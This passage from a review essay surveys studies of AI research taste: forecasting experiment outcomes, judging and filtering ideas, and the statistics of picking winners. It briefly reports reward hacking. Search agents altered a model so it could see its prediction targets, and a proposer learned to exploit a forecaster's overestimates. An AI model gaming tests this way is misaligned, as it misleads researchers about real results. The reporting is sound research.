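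Leakage can make models look much better at forecasting than they are, and it can change which one looks best. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), models did 5 to 26 percentage points better on events from before their training cutoffs than on later ones. When only events that no model could have seen were counted, the ranking of the models had a correlation of just 0.53 with the original ranking.

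Predicting research may be less vulnerable to leakage. In *PreScience* (2026), models had to describe what upcoming papers would contribute. Two of the three models scored slightly worse on papers from the month after their training cutoff than on papers from the month before, and the third scored slightly better. But the training data may contain little about an obscure paper from the month before the cutoff, so this comparison could miss leakage of older, better-known results.

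Comparing results before and after a training cutoff also may not reveal leakage. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) reports nearly the same accuracy for GPT-4.1 in both periods, but doesn't treat this as proof that there was no leakage. The topics may have differed in difficulty, and a company's stated cutoff doesn't identify every document in the training data. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), a study of economic forecasts, makes a cleaner comparison between several versions of one model whose training data stopped at different dates. If only the versions trained after an event can predict it, they have probably memorized it.

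Leakage affects the tests of research forecasts to different degrees. Wen and colleagues applied a cutoff date to both the training data and the papers their system could search, and their unpublished ideas provide a small further check. Mule and colleagues' main test lacks these protections. It has methods from the same years in both the training and test sets, so a model could learn which techniques were winning in a given period. Most of their trained models did favour newer methods on the pairs with the largest gaps. Someone choosing a project this year doesn't know which techniques will do well over the next few years.

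Bansal and colleagues ran new experiments on old competitions. They barred the agents that wrote the code from looking up past solutions, but the predictors may have been trained on some. A model trained on the winning solutions can predict that a change will help because it brings the code closer to one of them. This is less serious than memorizing the exact results, which no model could have done because nobody had published scores for these changes. But the same model could do worse on a problem nobody has worked on before.

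### Forecasting new experiments

Researchers can largely avoid leakage by running their own experiments and keeping the results private. Jaffe and Sherburn did this with 1,173 experiments from *TasteVal*, whose tasks they have not released. In *TasteVal*, people or models design a series of experiments to solve a machine-learning problem. For this test, a model read the task and the results so far, then predicted the score of a later experiment in the series.

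Jaffe and Sherburn divided each error by the typical change between one experiment and the next in that series. Predicting that the score would stay the same gave an average error of 0.61. To find out how much error was unavoidable, they repeated 24 experiments nine times each. Even a perfect forecaster would have had an error of at least 0.21, because results vary from run to run. The best models' average error was halfway between these two figures. Predicting the best score so far gave an error of 0.56, and the best models removed a little over 40% of the avoidable error in that rule.

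In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how much a forecaster gains from reading about earlier experiments. They call the forecaster a research world model, meaning that it predicts what will happen if a researcher makes a particular change. They ran more than 2,600 experiments in nine settings, using about 172,000 hours of high-end processor time. The forecaster, Claude Opus 5, received no extra training and read the records of earlier experiments in its prompt.

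The table shows how well its predicted ranking of new experiments matched the actual ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The middle column gives the scores for a simple method that predicts the median result of similar past experiments.

| Setting | Opus 5 without records | Similar past experiments | Opus 5 with records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training a small language model from scratch | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
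| Training a diffusion language model | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Improving a model at mathematics | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Improving a model at coding | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Making a model run faster | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.88 |

In four of the five settings, the simple method with records did better than Opus 5 without them. Wang and colleagues tried 13 models as the forecaster in the first setting, and the weakest with records (0.64) beat the strongest without them (0.62). Giving Opus 5 the maximum reasoning effort raised its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding the records at the lowest effort raised it to 0.89.

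Records from other settings helped less. Across five settings that all involved training small language models from scratch, they raised the average correlation from 0.63 to 0.73, and the improvement was clearly larger than chance in three of the five. These settings are similar, so the result doesn't show that records from language models would help in a field like robotics. The simple method did much worse here, at 0.36, because the same change can have different effects on different models. In one case, it predicted that a variant of the Muon training method would help because similar changes had helped elsewhere, but the model already used Muon and the variant made it worse. Opus 5 predicted the result almost exactly without any records.

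A forecaster that is accurate on a fixed set of ideas can still fail when another model is trained to propose ideas that it scores highly. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose experiments, using a forecaster's predicted gains as the reward. When the forecaster had only a fixed set of records, its rankings eventually became worse than random, because training had favoured ideas whose gains it overestimated. The researchers largely prevented this by regularly running some of the forecaster's top-ranked ideas and adding the results to its records. Commenters on Leike's 2022 post had worried about this problem, but here the experiments provided a way to correct it.

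### What a reviewer's knowledge adds

A good reviewer knows which methods have worked before, how large their effects usually are and when they tend to fail, and this knowledge helps with forecasting. In a test on 600 pairs, Wen and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 42.0% to 53.0% when it could read summaries of full papers. Summaries based only on abstracts lowered it to 38.8%, perhaps because abstracts leave out the detailed comparisons that show which parts of a method matter. They also trained an older model, GPT-3.5, on the same pairs, but it reached only 53.7%. GPT-3.5 was weaker in general, and its knowledge stopped in 2021, before much of the relevant research.

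Papers contain far less about failures, because authors usually report the version of a method that worked and seldom describe the versions they abandoned. The records that Wang and colleagues used include changes that made a model worse, along with the exact setup in which this happened. For the addition study, a reviewer might know that training on easier examples first has helped in some published work, but the group's own notes might include two earlier failures of that approach with this model. Those notes, which no reviewer would have seen, would probably be more useful for predicting the next result.

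The habits of reviewing may not help much either. A reviewer checks whether the evidence supports a claim, and can do this well without predicting what the evidence will be. Most of the experts in Wen and colleagues' study had published on the topics they judged, yet their majority vote did no better than chance. Outside machine learning, *SciPredict* tested forecasts of 405 experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. Human experts were right about 20% of the time, and the models scored between 14% and 26%. These scores can't be compared directly with the others because the questions weren't simple choices between two methods, but they suggest that knowing a field well often isn't enough to predict the result of a new experiment.

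## How much does selecting ideas with a model improve the research?

A model can judge ideas much better than chance and still improve the resulting research very little. The improvement depends on how closely the model's scores track the ideas' true value, how much that value varies among them, and how many ideas there are to choose from.

### The gain from taking the top idea

Suppose the true values of a group's ideas follow a bell curve with a spread (standard deviation) of σ. A judge's scores also follow a bell curve, and their correlation with the true values is *r*. If the group takes the top-scoring idea out of *N*, it can expect to beat the average idea by

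gain = *r* × σ × *E*(*N*)

Here *E*(*N*) is the average maximum of *N* random draws from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. A perfect judge would gain σ × *E*(*N*), so *r* is the share of the possible gain that a real judge delivers. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula that is accurate for up to 100 million draws:

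*E*(*N*) ≈ (0.2069 × ln(ln *N*) + 0.942)⁴

This is about 1.74 for 15 ideas, 2.5 for 100, 3.2 for 1,000 and 4.9 for a million. With 15 ideas, a judge with an *r* of 0.7 therefore gains 1.2σ, and one with an *r* of 0.2 gains 0.35σ.

Because *E*(*N*) grows slowly, a bigger pool is a poor substitute for a better judge. A judge with an *r* of 0.2 gains 0.65σ by choosing from 1,000 ideas, which is less than the 0.72σ that a judge with an *r* of 0.7 gains by choosing from four. The weaker judge would gain only about 0.97σ by choosing from the million ideas that Leike imagined.

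Most experiments report pairwise accuracy instead of a correlation. Under the same bell-curve assumptions, one can be converted to the other:

pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*) ÷ π

The table shows estimates, calculated with this formula, of how much a judge improves the chosen idea when it picks one from 15. The last column shows how many randomly picked ideas a group without a judge would have to test and compare to do equally well, if the tests were perfectly accurate.

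| Pairwise accuracy | *r* | Gain from the top idea of 15 | Random ideas to test for the same gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 53% | 0.09 | 0.16σ | Fewer than 2 |
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.54σ | About 2 |
| 67% | 0.51 | 0.88σ | About 3 |
| 75% | 0.71 | 1.23σ | 5 or 6 |
| 84% | 0.88 | 1.52σ | About 10 |

Claude Fable 5's 60% score on *TASTE* would be worth about one extra experiment if the researchers' preferences in that test matched the ideas' true value.

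A few research ideas may be worth far more than the rest, in which case the values of ideas don't follow a bell curve. The gain from selection would then depend mostly on whether the model can identify those few, and its accuracy on ordinary pairs of ideas may not predict whether it can.

The correlation also shrinks when the candidates are more alike, as it did for the trainee pilots. Suppose each score is the true value plus a random error, and *r* is 0.5. The errors must then have three times the variance of the true values, because

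*r* = σ ÷ √(σ² + error variance)

and 1 ÷ √(1 + 3) is 0.5. If the group switches to a pool of similar ideas with half the spread, and the judge's errors stay the same size, *r* falls to 0.5 ÷ √(0.25 + 3), or about 0.28. The gain from 15 ideas falls even further, from 0.87σ to 0.24σ in the original units, because the ideas also differ less. A judge that looks useful on a varied benchmark may therefore add little when one model has written all the candidates.

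### Why the winner disappoints

The top-scoring idea usually turns out worse than its score suggests. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that this happens even when scores are right on average, because the option with the highest score is likely to be one whose score was too high. In their simplest example, which appears in the reference entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chosen option is worth 0.85 less than its estimate on average.

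Experimental results have the same problem. In the addition study, suppose the group tries 15 ways of ordering the practice problems, all equally good, and each score varies by 3 points from run to run. If the group runs each ordering once, the best will beat the average by about 5.2 points through luck alone. If it averages five runs of each, the lead shrinks to about 2.3 points.

When the options do differ, part of the winner's lead is real. If *r* is 0.5 and each score is again the true value plus an error, the top-scoring idea of 15 will, on average, score about 3.5σ above the mean, but its true value will be only 0.87σ above the mean. Multiplying the lead in score by *r*² gives the expected true lead.

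The correction is called shrinkage. According to the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Smith and Winkler used a version called hierarchical Bayesian analysis, as did the blogger and a co-author in a similar paper a year later. This analysis uses the spread of all the estimates to help determine how far to pull each one towards the average. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, developed another version for large programmes of online experiments at Meta. They note that the bias grows with the noise in the results and falls as the true effect gets larger.

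If every score is equally noisy, shrinkage leaves the ranking unchanged, but it helps a group decide whether even the top idea is worth pursuing. When some scores are noisier than others, shrinkage can also change the ranking. For example, an idea from an unfamiliar field might have a high but unreliable score, and shrinkage could move it below an idea with a more reliable score. *Valuing Winners* (2026) shows that the best correction also depends on the decision-maker's goal.

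### Filtering a mostly bad pool

Some systems use the judge to approve or reject each idea instead of picking a single winner. The effect on the pool is easiest to calculate in odds, meaning the number of sound ideas for each unsound one:

odds after filtering = odds before × (share of sound ideas passed ÷ share of unsound ideas passed)

Suppose 20 of a group's 100 ideas are sound, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The table uses the error rates that Ho and colleagues measured on *SoundnessBench*. The expert row covers only the 327 proposals experts judged.

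| Filter | Sound ideas passed, out of 20 | Unsound ideas passed, out of 80 | Share of passed ideas that are sound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Average model, standard prompt | 18 | 59 | 24% |
| Average model, strict prompt | 7 | 16 | 31% |
| GPT-5.4, standard prompt | 15 | 28 | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, strict prompt | 12 | 19 | 39% |
| Human experts | 12 | 7 | 64% |

With the standard prompt, selection by the average model hardly changes the proportion of sound ideas. The strict prompt helps more, but it discards nearly two-thirds of the sound ideas. This loss matters little to a group that can generate more ideas with a model, but a group with only five ideas might lose the one it needed.

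Si and colleagues' researchers spent 103 hours per idea. At that rate, a group with no filter would need about 515 hours of work for each sound idea it carried out. The average model would cut this to about 435 hours with the standard prompt and 330 with the strict one, and the experts to about 160. Even a mediocre filter can therefore save more work than it takes, because having a model read a proposal takes almost none.

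These estimates are probably optimistic, since Ho and colleagues left out borderline proposals and a real pool would contain many. Adding a second filter with the same error rates as the strict prompt would raise the share of sound ideas from 31% to 45% if the two filters' mistakes were unrelated. Similar models probably share many mistakes, though, so the real improvement would be smaller.

### Choosing which program to run

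Foster and colleagues measured what a judge adds to a working research agent. They used 20 machine-learning tasks, such as answering questions about language or predicting values in a table. The agent had 24 hours on one graphics processor for each task. It repeatedly modified its best program so far and ran the new version. A score of 0 matches the worst agent on the task, and 1 matches the best published result when the benchmark came out.

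In the new version, the agent writes 15 modified programs at each step but runs only one. A judge chooses it through a knockout tournament, comparing programs in pairs after reading the code and the scores of earlier programs. The judge and the agent are the same model, Qwen3.6-27B, so a stronger model can't account for any improvement. A second version of the judge can also run short pilot experiments before it decides.

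| How the agent picks one of the 15 programs | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| At random | 0.684 |
| The judge reads the programs | 0.711 |
| The judge also runs pilot experiments, except when fixing bugs | 0.729 |
| Every program runs, and the agent keeps the one with the best validation score | 0.748 |
| Every program runs, and the agent keeps the one with the best hidden test score | 0.759 |

The last two rows show roughly how much a better judge could achieve. Foster and colleagues ran all 15 programs at each step but counted only the chosen one's running time towards the 24 hours, which no real agent could do. Even so, the average score rose by only 0.064 when the agent chose programs by their validation scores. Judging from the code alone achieved 42% of this gain, and pilot experiments raised that to 70%.

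The improvements are modest and not very certain. On a randomly chosen task, a random run with the judge scores higher than a random run without it about 59% of the time. The margin of error for both judges reaches almost down to 50%, which would mean no improvement. An agent with either judge reached the unaided agent's 24-hour score in about 15 hours. The first judge spent about 40 minutes of each day-long run reading the programs. The main results don't count this time, but subtracting it lowers the score only from 0.711 to 0.708.

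Foster and colleagues also tested judges on 1,000 pairs of programs from earlier runs on 40 other tasks, involving images, video and sound. A judge was right if it chose the program that led to the better final score after further modifications.

| Judge | Pairwise accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5, reading only | 64.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reading only | 67.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, after reading three models' arguments | 69.4% |
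| GPT-5, with 5 minutes for pilot experiments | 78.5% |
| GPT-5, with 30 minutes | 82.8% |
| GPT-5, with 4 hours | 84.0% |

Five minutes of experiments helped far more than extra opinions did. By the earlier formula, GPT-5's *r* would rise from about 0.44 to 0.78. Both figures are probably too high, because Foster and colleagues removed pairs with nearly equal scores. The test may also favour pilot experiments. Pilots measure early performance, and the agents in the earlier runs spent more time improving programs that started well, which gave those programs more chances to reach a high score.

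In the working agent, pilots added only 0.018 to the score because they took time the agent could have spent on full runs. The agent's scores rose slowly at first but overtook the others later. Designing informative pilots was also difficult. The model tended to stop early, so Foster and colleagues told it that it had 45 minutes when it had five. Pilots on the full dataset were more reliable than pilots on a sample, and removing a program's data augmentation (artificial variations of the training examples) to save time made pilots much less reliable.

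The judges that only read the programs were 81.2% accurate when they cited at least five scores from earlier runs and 65.1% accurate when they cited none. Some pairs may simply have had more relevant history, but the result fits Wang and colleagues' finding about records of past experiments.

Foster and colleagues also used the judge to choose the agent's final answer from programs that had already run. The judge did no better than picking the program with the highest validation score. On tasks with a reliable score, judgment seems useful mainly before the experiment is run.

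### Ranking one's own proposals

Choosing at random is an easy baseline to beat. A model asked for five ideas may start with the one it would rank highest, in which case asking it to rank them adds little. The experiments in *rTaste* allow a comparison between selecting ideas with a model and simply taking the first one.

Six leading models each read seven papers on natural language processing, none more than about two months old. For each paper, a model proposed five small experiments working alone and another five as a team of several copies. It set a numerical threshold that each result would have to pass and estimated the chance of passing. It then ranked each set of five by how much they were worth pursuing. One model once refused to work on a paper, which left 415 experiments. Two other agents wrote the code and attempted all of them, including the lowest-ranked, and got results for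 412.

Three language models then audited the results and ranked each set of five experiments by research value. The proposing model's top choice matched the auditors' favourite in 38% of sets, compared with 20% for a random choice. But this was only three percentage points more often than the experiment the model had written first, with a margin of error from −8 to 15, so the model's ranking may have added nothing. The top choice was also the experiment written first in 47% of sets.

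Models tended to write the most obvious experiments first. To identify these, each of the six models listed ten follow-ups after reading only the paper. Items on these lists matched 61% of the experiments that models wrote first and 35% of those they wrote fifth. For one paper about generating text faster, each of the four larger models began with the same check of the paper's argument, both alone and as a team. Obvious experiments can be sensible, but a group hardly needs a ranking to find them.

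The models were better at forecasting. *rTaste* measures this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where passing counts as 1 and failing as 0. Lower scores are better. If a model gives an experiment an 80% chance of passing, the error is 0.2² = 0.04 if it passes and 0.8² = 0.64 if it fails.

| Forecaster | Brier score |
| --- | --- |
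| The pass rate for the other six papers | 0.240 |
| The model that proposed the experiment | 0.192 |
| The average forecast of six models that read only the paper and the plans | 0.179 |

A new copy of the proposing model forecast about as well as the original, even though the copy had read only the paper and the plans, while the original had also searched the literature and could read the paper's code. This may be because each plan had to be detailed enough for a different agent to carry out, so a reader could learn most of what the proposer knew.

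Being able to forecast results didn't make the models good at choosing which experiments to run. Their first choices passed the threshold 47% of the time and their last choices 29% of the time, so they favoured experiments that were likely to succeed. But an experiment can succeed without teaching much. The models that reviewed the evidence judged that a fifth of the sound experiments that passed were inconclusive, while half of those that missed their thresholds were informative, mostly because the results counted against the hypothesis. A group that wants to learn as much as possible should often run an experiment whose result it can't predict.

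The 38% figure depends on three language-model auditors, two of which had also proposed experiments. The auditors caught eight of ten errors that another model had planted in finished experiments and raised no false alarms on the originals. Their agreement with each other was moderate on research value but poor on whether an experiment had followed its plan. No human experts ranked the same experiments.

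The auditors had also seen the results, and they gave higher ranks to experiments that had passed. The proposers may have matched the auditors' favourites partly because both preferred successful experiments. The proposers also knew that all five experiments would run, so they had little reason to think hard about the order. A stricter test would let each model run only one or two experiments.

### Choosing one experiment at a time

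In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn let models and experts choose each experiment after seeing the results of the previous ones, as researchers usually do. The same coding agent writes all the programs, so the comparison depends mostly on who chooses better experiments and learns more from them. Each attempt has 40 hours of processor time and up to 120 hours overall.

The main measure, the compute multiplier, is the processor time the experts' best attempt took to reach a given score, divided by the processor time the model took. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3, so it could typically match an expert result that took 40 hours of processor time in about 17 hours. The margin of error runs from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because the multiplier varied widely among the eight tasks.

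The human baseline was strong. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts with relevant research experience and paid them to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours before they began. At least two experts attempted each task, and only the best attempt counted, while the model's score is an average over six attempts per task. However, the experts couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results, as many researchers now do. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including processor time, while an attempt by an expert cost $9,123.

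This is much stronger evidence of useful judgment than the *rTaste* results, but the task is different. Someone else has chosen the problem and provided a way to score solutions, and scoring usually takes under ten minutes. The score quickly reveals a poor choice, and the model can then try something else. Its multiplier therefore reflects its skill at interpreting results as well as predicting them.

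Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much the models relied on the scoring method by hiding it in four tasks. The models still knew roughly what to achieve but had to build their own measures of progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With so few tasks, both drops could be due to chance. The human baseline still came from the version with the scoring method, so the lower multipliers don't show that experts would have done better under the same conditions.

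Some of the models' choices also exposed them to the optimizer's curse. The strongest human attempts began by measuring how much a score varied from run to run, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, while people usually changed one thing at a time, which makes it easier to tell what caused an improvement.

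Thinking for longer between experiments may help. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep working until it had written at least 200,000 tokens (each about a short word) or the current experiment had finished. It often wrote down numerical predictions and decided in advance what would make it stop an experiment. Its multiplier was 1.38 times as high as before, though the margin of error includes no improvement. The total cost rose by 53%.

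A high multiplier doesn't necessarily come from original ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the models' chosen solutions, and it found none with a component missing from the existing literature. Most of the successful ones combined known methods. The experts' solutions were similar, with 72% combining known methods, 20% following an existing recipe and 8% changing part of a known method. Choosing well among familiar options can save a lot of computing time, but it is only part of research taste.

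### Testing ideas in bulk

When experiments are cheap, a group can run all of them instead of predicting which will work. In *rTaste*, a model working alone could propose five experiments and have them run for an average of $15 in total, so even a perfect judge would have saved only a few dollars.

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system that tests ideas in bulk. A language model generates ten batches of 50 or 80 ideas, and a model turns each idea into code. The system runs the code on many processors at once and returns the scores. For each new batch, the model combines some of the ideas that beat the baseline and also generates ideas unlike the earlier ones. The split is even at first, then gradually shifts towards combining successful ideas.

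They tried the system on two tasks: training a small language model to solve math problems, and training another to a fixed level of performance as quickly as possible.

| | Baseline | Best idea from the search | Best human result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy in mathematics | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Training time | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

In mathematics, the search did about as well as the best student in a Stanford class given the same problem as an assignment. On training time, it was far behind the leading human entry in a long-running public competition.

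GPT-5's ideas for new algorithms averaged 44.5% in mathematics, below the baseline, but the best of them reached 60.0%. Bulk testing works well here because the ideas vary widely and the test identifies the good ones. Testing also improved later ideas. Si and colleagues had GPT-5 propose 240 ideas without feedback, and compared them with three batches of 80 ideas with feedback between batches. The batches did better from the second one onwards.

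However, 69.4% is probably a little too high, because the search measured accuracy on the same problems it used to pick the winner. Luck can't plausibly explain the 21-point gain, but the 0.6-point lead over the best student means little. Searching for high scores also finds ways to exploit mistakes in the test. Early in the project, models repeatedly changed the language model so that it could see the text it was supposed to predict, until the researchers fixed that part of the code.

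Si and colleagues also used the results as a reward to train the model that proposes ideas. Average accuracy in mathematics rose from 25.3% to 34.3%, counting failed programs as zero, but the best result in each batch didn't improve. On the other problem, two simple ideas made up 51 of 128 proposals at the start and 119 at the end. Training raised the average but reduced the spread of the ideas (σ in the formula for the gain), so picking the best of a batch gained less. The reward also discouraged complicated ideas, because their code failed more often.

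This training also took a lot of computing. Each batch of 128 ideas for the second problem ran on 1,024 processors at once. At 25 minutes per idea, a batch took more than 400 processor hours, and the training went through 68 batches. Si and colleagues kept the models small to make this feasible, and they warn that ideas that work at a small scale may fail on larger models or other data. A group that wants to train a large model still has to predict which of the ideas that worked on small models will also work on its own.

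The system is also limited by the agent that writes the code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 84% of its own mathematics ideas to run, but GPT-5 got only 42% of Sonnet's ideas to run. A group that ranked ideas by these results would count many untested ideas as failures. Si and colleagues also deliberately picked two problems for which a computer could already score every idea.

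## Do models choose worthwhile problems on their own?

Si and colleagues chose the problems for their system, and people also narrowed the options in most of the other experiments. *TasteVal* supplies a task, while *rTaste* and Scientific Thinker start from a particular paper. A group that wants models to set its research direction also needs to know what models choose with less guidance.

### Choosing a project's next step

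Trehan and Chopra built their 80 pairs from 19 machine-learning papers. For each pair, a model read a project's goal, the hypotheses the researchers had tested and the main results. It then chose between a next step the authors had recommended and one from a similar paper. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had rewritten all the options in the same style and removed alternatives that were implausible or too close to the authors' suggestions.

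The table shows five of the eight models.

| Model | Chose the authors' direction in both orders | Chose the alternative in both orders | Changed with the order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.5% | 15.0% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 57.5% | 30.0% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% | 26.2% | 18.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.0% | 36.2% | 13.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.0% | 35.0% | 20.0% |
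| Random guessing | 25% | 25% | 50% |

The models often disagreed with the authors on the same pairs. At least four of the eight models consistently chose the alternative on 24 pairs, and all eight did so on three. If the models had disagreed with the authors independently of one another, at their average rate, four or more would have done so on only about 11 pairs. Either some alternatives looked better to any careful reader, or the models share preferences that the authors don't have. In several cases, models chose testing existing work at a larger scale or in new settings over a new method or an application. But Trehan and Chopra didn't adjust for how often each kind of option was available.

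In a small pilot, ten people made 95 choices on 23 of the pairs and picked the authors' direction 61.1% of the time. Three of them made 55 of those choices, and the typical participant had three years of machine learning experience. Each person saw a pair in only one order, so guessing would give 50%. Counting each order as a separate choice puts the models' results on roughly the same scale, because a model whose choice changes with the order picks the authors' direction in exactly one of two tries. Counted this way, the eight models picked the authors' direction between 55% and 76% of the time, a range that includes the people's result.

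A model can disagree with the authors without being wrong. Researchers may recommend work that suits their own skills and equipment, and the alternatives were also real recommendations from similar projects. One pair came from Si and colleagues' system for testing ideas in bulk, where training had made the ideas less varied. Si and colleagues recommended improving the agent that writes the code so that it could handle more complex ideas. Claude Opus 4.5 chose combining the generation and verification of ideas, because it judged the loss of variety to be the main problem. Both are reasonable responses to the same results, and only further research could show which is more useful.

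Agreement with the authors doesn't prove good judgment either, because a rule that picked whichever option was closer in wording to the project description would have matched them on 80% of the pairs, more than any model did.

Most of the departures tested were mistakes about what the authors wanted rather than deliberate disagreements. Trehan and Chopra took the cases where a model had consistently chosen the alternative and asked seven of the models to predict what the authors would choose. The models stuck with the alternative in 73% of these cases and switched consistently to the authors' direction in only 7%.

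### Comparing proposals with later papers

*IdeaTaste* gave models much more freedom to choose a problem. Agents built on six models searched papers published through 2025 in one of four areas, such as code generation, and wrote research proposals. The study compared these proposals with the papers researchers in the same area released between January and August 2026.

The first measure compares what the two groups cite. The similarity between a proposal and a paper is the number of references they share divided by the number that appear in either. If a proposal cites 20 papers, a human paper cites 30, and they share 10, the similarity is 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25. Each document gets the score of its closest counterpart in the other group. If the proposals average *a* and the human papers average *b*, the matching score is

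2*ab* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

This is high only if both averages are high. Proposals that all resemble papers in one small area of the field would have a high *a* but a low *b*.

To compare ideas, a language model summarises each abstract under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another model then decides whether any of the five proposals most similar to a given human paper agrees with it under each heading. Rare agreements count for more. If a share *p* of human papers agree with another human paper under a heading, that heading's weight is −log₂ *p*, so a share of 25% gives a weight of 2 and a share of 4% gives about 4.6.

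Idea diversity is the weighted share of a proposal's headings that have no match in any similar proposal from the same group of agents. Citation diversity is high when proposals cite enough papers and don't keep citing the same ones.

These scores need a benchmark because researchers don't duplicate one another's work either, so *IdeaTaste* also compares the 2026 papers with one another. The agents averaged about 26% of this human benchmark for citations and 18% for ideas. The table breaks down the idea scores of two models that received no assigned topic, showing the percentage of human papers that had a match, averaged over the four areas.

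| Part of the idea | Matched by another human paper | Matched by Llama 4 Scout | Matched by DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Problem | 24% | 6% | 1.7% |
| Motivation | 36% | 11% | 1.9% |
| Approach | 5% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Research plan | 5% | 1.0% | 0.02% |

Both models matched problems and motivations far more often than approaches or plans, but so did the human papers, because an approach is more specific than a problem. Relative to the human papers, Llama 4 Scout did no worse on approaches than on problems, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash did somewhat worse on approaches and much worse on plans.

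One example concerns large models made of many parts, called experts, that a computer has to load as needed. Researchers trained such a model to reuse the experts it had just used. A language model's proposal for the same problem left the large model unchanged and tried to predict which experts it would need, so the computer could load them early. Another proposal from the same language model matched the researchers' approach.

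*IdeaTaste* concludes that the models' main weakness is in turning a problem into a concrete approach, more than in finding the directions a community works on. This conclusion fits best when someone has assigned the topics. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash had no assigned topic in automated research, it also chose from a narrow range of problems. It wrote as many proposals as there were human papers, but they covered 36 distinct tasks, compared with 200 in the human papers. With assigned topics and access to earlier proposals, its proposals covered 192. The agents then covered most of the tasks and methods in the human papers, but only about half of the combinations of task and method, weighted by how common they were.

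Matching later papers is a poor measure of quality. Llama 4 Scout matched more human ideas than any other model, but its proposals got the lowest ratings from 11 reviewers who judged 192 proposals and papers without knowing which were which. Its proposals scored 22.5 out of 100 overall, compared with 46.9 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 49.5 for the human papers.

The reviewers saw few of the proposals that matched no human paper as good ideas that everyone else had missed. They gave these proposals an average of 47 for expected success, compared with 54 for matched proposals and about 71 for human papers. However, the human papers reported finished work, and the researchers had probably already dropped some ideas that failed. Nobody carried out the proposals, so a few of the 48 unmatched ones could still be valuable.

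### Forecasting what a field will do next

In *ForeSci*, Tian, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested models on 500 decisions about AI research, such as which direction would gain momentum or which bottleneck to tackle. The models could search only papers from before a cutoff date, usually in late 2025, and the answer key came from later work.

Models scored an average of 0.62 for agreement with later research when they answered without searching, and 0.64 when they worked as agents that gathered and cited evidence. A statistical model trained on people's ratings also scored the agents' answers as more persuasive, at 0.65 on average compared with 0.60. The two scales aren't comparable, but someone reading the answers can see only how persuasive they are. One agent ranked better tests for robots and other physically embodied AI last because the tools were immature, though a field's immaturity can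 also be a reason to start working in it. The agent's evidence was well sourced, but the answer key ranked the same gap first.

*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* describes a more open test. A model writes five ideas for a field and gets credit if at least one matches a paper from about the next four months. Given a summary of recent papers, GPT-4.1 succeeded 76% of the time and the smaller Qwen2.5-14B 95% of the time.

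Qwen2.5-14B's ideas were also broader. In a sample of forecasts from several models, the broadest ideas had a match about 41% of the time and the narrowest about 21%. A forecast that someone will study the order of training examples is almost certain to come true, but it wouldn't help the addition group choose between sorting problems by digits and sorting them by carries. Broad wording may also help explain why Llama 4 Scout matched so many papers in *IdeaTaste*. Even people find such matches hard to judge. In an earlier version of the forecasting study, eight annotators agreed only slightly more than they would have by chance.

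### Staying close to the starting papers

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, studied the range of ideas that agents produce. They tested five agent designs built on five language models, giving the agents sets of five related papers and asking for new research ideas. The agents produced 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, from pancreatic cancer to offshore wind.

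The researchers measured variety with a model that turns each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that similar texts are close together. Two AI ideas in the same area were 0.554 apart on average, compared with 0.599 for two human papers. AI ideas were also closer to their starting papers (0.322) than later human papers citing those same papers were (0.410). Using several models added little variety, because ideas from different models were still closer together than human papers were.

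The design may explain part of this. An idea based on five papers will tend to resemble their average, while a human paper may cite one of them only in passing. Agents that could search for more papers moved further from the starting set but didn't close the gap.

Tang and Yang also found that only 10.5% of the ideas contained a research question absent from the five starting papers, while 90.4% contained a new method. Interpreting these figures requires the same count for human follow-up papers, many of which also apply new methods to old questions. But together with *IdeaTaste*, they suggest that agents often take a question from the literature and choose a different method than researchers do.

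The person who writes the instructions can also steer the choice unintentionally. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) built a system in which an agent looks for problems in other fields, screens its candidate questions and gets a critique from a different model. In 13 trial runs, the questions tended to change a lot when Fujimura reworded the brief description of the research area. After trying several areas, Fujimura settled on telling the system to apply a new technology to a societal problem. The agent then formulated its own questions, and the system completed five papers without human input on the research. AI reviewers rated the papers at or near workshop level.

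### Would a filter reject unusual directions?

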